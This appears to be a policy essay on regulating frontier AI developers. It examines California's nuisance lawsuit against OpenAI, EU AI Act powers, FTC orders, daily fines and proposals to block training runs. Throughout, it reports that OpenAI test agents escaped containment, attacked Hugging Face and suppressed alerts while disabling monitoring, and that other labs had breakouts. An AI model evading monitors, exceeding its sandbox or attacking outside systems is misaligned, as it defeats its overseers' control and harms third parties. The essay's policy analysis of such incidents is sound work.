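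The nuisance claim treats OpenAI's testing as a danger to the community, like a leaking factory. Courts have disagreed about using nuisance law against companies whose products cause widespread harm. In 2021, for example, Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million award against Johnson & Johnson over opioids. California's complaint is about OpenAI's conduct on its own computers, which is closer to a traditional nuisance than selling a product is. OpenAI could still argue that it has fixed the problem and that no nuisance remains for the court to remove.

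The fixes OpenAI promised in August included more isolated test environments, less internet access, tighter control over model weights and much more computing power for monitoring (Holtzclaw, 2026, *'Autonomous' Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*). But in early October the company reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That report helps California's argument that OpenAI's own promises aren't enough.

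The state wants a court order changing OpenAI's practices, the removal of the nuisance, any profits from the risky conduct, and civil penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. There are two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls. The total depends almost entirely on what the court counts:

- Counting the 80 losses of control, the penalty is 80 × 2 × $2,500, or $400,000.
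- Counting each of the 17,600 hostile actions, it is 17,600 × 2 × $2,500, or $88 million.
- Counting each of a million Californians who saw a misleading statement, it is $5 billion.

The last figure is an illustration, but courts have used similar methods. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. A penalty that starts at $2,500 can therefore become very large, but a developer can't predict the total well enough to be deterred by it as Becker's formula assumes.

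A court order could do more for safety than the money. It might require outside inspectors, or forbid certain tests until OpenAI can show that it would notice an escape. A judge can issue a preliminary order early in a case if the danger is pressing. Otherwise, an order may take years. California officials first sued lead paint makers under nuisance law in 2000, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019.

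### The complaint that OpenAI was singled out

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published since July, its stronger safeguards and its framework for recognising when agents depart from instructions.

Anthropic and Meta also had breakouts. According to Johnson, METR and similar organisations have testified to Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test. On 30 September Bonta said that his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng 2026, *Rob Bonta*), but by the time of the lawsuit he had sued only one of them.

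The known facts are worse for OpenAI, however. Hundreds of its agents took part, the attack lasted for days, and the victim had to tell the company about it. Bonta blames a culture that put growth and fast development ahead of safety, and *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) quotes him calling the attack its "predictable result". Under the ordinary logic of graduated sanctions, a regulator can start with the most serious case and needn't wait until it can sue everyone.

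OpenAI's stronger objection concerns disclosure. The company announced the attack even though SB 53 did not require it to, and it gave investigators the figure of 80 incidents that now appears in the introduction to the state's complaint. Rivals may conclude that they should count incidents less carefully. California could reduce this effect by stating publicly how much it will lower a penalty when a company reports an incident early and in full. It would have to withhold the reduction if the company then refused to supply the details, as the state alleges happened here.

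### What the European Union can do

The European Union has stronger legal powers on paper. Its AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and on 2 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce those rules. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and discuss a solution with the developer. If that fails, the Commission can require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

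The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. The Commission considers how serious the breach was and how long it lasted when setting the fine. The same maximum applies to a developer that withholds information, gives misleading answers or denies access to a model.

The Act fits the agent incidents less well. The attack on Hugging Face happened in July, before the AI Office could fine anyone. The Act also exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. OpenAI's agents were running on experimental models, so the company could argue that the Act doesn't cover the incident at all.

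But the Act's duties for the most capable models include assessing and reducing risks that stem from their "development", which would mean little if everything before release were exempt. The research exemption also excludes testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI would answer that this phrase refers to planned trials, and that it never meant its agents to reach the real world. The regulators have the better argument about purpose, because an exemption for laboratory activity makes sense only while that activity stays in the laboratory, but the wording leaves OpenAI a serious defence.

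Many developers have also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which explains how to comply with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories agree to manage risks throughout a model's life and to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning of it. The code's four main dangers are the same four that OpenAI promised to rate in its governance framework, so a missing rating could lead to questions from regulators in the EU as well as California.

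Astra is on the market, so the AI Office can ask whether it shares the weaknesses that let experimental agents escape, even before settling whether the exemption applies. This request is a sensible low-level step because it produces information whether or not a penalty follows.

Fines will take longer. The Commission opened its first cases against Apple and Meta under another technology law, the Digital Markets Act, in March 2024 and fined them 13 months later. A frontier developer can train and release more than one generation of models in that time.

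### The fines beside a developer's income

OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion, or roughly $1.5 million an hour. The table compares the maximum penalties with that figure.

| Penalty | Maximum | Share of $13 billion | Time OpenAI needed to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 0.008% | 40 minutes |
| SB 53, 12 missing ratings | $12 million | 0.09% | 8 hours |
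| New York's law, a repeat violation | $3 million | 0.02% | 2 hours |
| Unfair competition, 80 incidents and two defendants | $400,000 | 0.003% | 16 minutes |
| EU AI Act | 3% of turnover, or $390 million | 3% | 11 days |

A European fine imposed in 2026 is based on last year's revenue, because the Act uses the previous financial year. Measuring the American fines against that same revenue makes them look more severe than they are, because OpenAI has grown since and now takes less time to earn the amount of a fixed fine. If its revenue doubled, it would earn the $1 million in 20 minutes, while the European maximum would double to $780 million.

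In the earlier worked example, a penalty had to exceed $100 million to deter a breach that was worth $50 million to the developer and that the regulator would detect half the time. Only the European maximum in the table is large enough. The Californian fine suits duties that cost little to meet, such as publishing a rating or filing a report on time. It can't deter a developer from skipping a safeguard that would delay its best model by a month.

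New York's experience suggests that legislators understand the principle of graduated sanctions but have trouble keeping the amounts high. In 2025 the legislature passed a bill with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Negotiations with the governor reduced these maximums to $1 million and $3 million, so the penalty still triples for repeat violations but remains small.

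The damage a legal finding does to a company's reputation could matter more than the fine. Customers would take a judgment that OpenAI broke the law more seriously than a watchdog's opinion, and the judgment might help private victims sue. The regulator therefore has a reason to bring cases over small breaches even when the penalty is trivial, if it can do so quickly and cheaply.

### Federal penalties that begin with the second breach

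The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that mislead consumers, including about safety, but under its main statute it generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. Instead, it obtains an order, often lasting 20 years. A company that breaks the order faces civil penalties for each violation.

A second penalty can be much larger than the first, as it was for Facebook. In 2012 the company accepted an FTC order over its privacy promises without paying a fine. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica later obtained data on as many as 87 million users. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its 2018 revenue, for breaking the order.

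The Facebook order did not prevent a large second breach, and the final penalty, though a record, came years after the data had leaked. Society could absorb those failures, but it would be reckless to follow the same sequence with a developer whose first misleading statement concerned the containment of a dangerous model. An order is more useful if it requires inspections from the first day, because the mild first sanction then improves detection as well as raising the penalty for the next offence.

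Congress could replace this patchwork. A comprehensive AI bill was still pending in November even though, as Barmann notes, OpenAI and Anthropic supported it.

### Penalties that grow by the day

Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner have proposed daily penalties for AI developers. A daily penalty grows until the company complies, whereas ordinary graduated sanctions increase only after the regulator catches a second breach.

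The EU already uses this method in its Digital Services Act, under which the Commission can charge a large online platform up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. At OpenAI's 2025 revenue, the maximum would be about $1.8 million a day. xAI's safety framework was 102 days late, so a penalty at that rate would have exceeded $180 million. The maximum for a single violation under SB 53 is $1 million. xAI would probably have published much sooner if it had faced the larger penalty.

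Daily penalties suit breaches that a company can end at any time, such as a missing report or an unanswered subpoena, but they do little about short, dangerous ones. At the same rate, OpenAI would have paid about $4.5 million for the two-and-a-half-day attack on Hugging Face. Daily penalties can also reward speed over quality. xAI met the original deadline for its framework with a draft that didn't apply to any model it was then developing, and a daily penalty would have encouraged it to stop there.

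Companies can fairly object that daily penalties keep accumulating while they dispute a rule's meaning in good faith. OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project over which framework counts could take a year to resolve, which would cost more than $650 million at $1.8 million a day. Few companies would risk defending themselves. A regulator could also collect more money by announcing a breach late. The obvious remedy is to start the penalties only when the company receives written notice, and to let a judge pause them during a reasonable dispute.

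### Power to block a training run

Dario Amodei's November 2026 plan would go further and let the government block risky training. This is an unusual request from the head of a frontier developer, since his company would be among the first that officials could stop. The plan is the only one of these measures that could be used before a dangerous model exists. The European Commission can order a model's recall, but its clearest powers concern models on the market, and California's lawsuit followed an attack.

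The government could block a run without proving that anyone had broken a promise. It would also decide when work could resume. OpenAI started its September pause and ended it six days later by its own judgement. Under a block, the company would have to persuade the government that the danger had passed, as the owners of Davis-Besse had to persuade the nuclear regulator.

A threshold based on the size of a training run would spare most smaller companies. This would reduce the risk of regulatory capture, in which large companies help write rules that only they can afford to follow. A blocking power that stopped Anthropic's own largest run would also be unlikely to protect the company's position.

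Political abuse is the more serious danger. In 2026 the federal government tried to cut Anthropic off from much of its business for keeping two limits on military use. Officials who can block training could use that power against a company that had criticised them, or threaten to use it in a negotiation over something else. An independent agency, published criteria and a court hearing within days would reduce this risk. A block should also expire unless the agency renews it with fresh evidence, so that officials can't punish a company by leaving an old block in place.

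The agency would need to know about a training run before it began and understand what made it risky. Much of the danger in July came from how OpenAI tested its models and how little it watched them, rather than from how much computing power it used to train them. An agency that could stop only large training runs might have had no authority over those tests. To cover them, the law would also have to let officials stop testing and internal use, which would involve inspectors much more in the companies' daily work.

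A developer that expected its government to block a large training run might also train in another country or divide the run into smaller ones. Checking with the companies that supply computing power is the best way to detect both, because a run of this size needs a very large number of chips for weeks or months. Blocking one country's developers would still leave foreign rivals free to continue, so the power to block runs improves safety most when other governments also have it and agree on when to use it.
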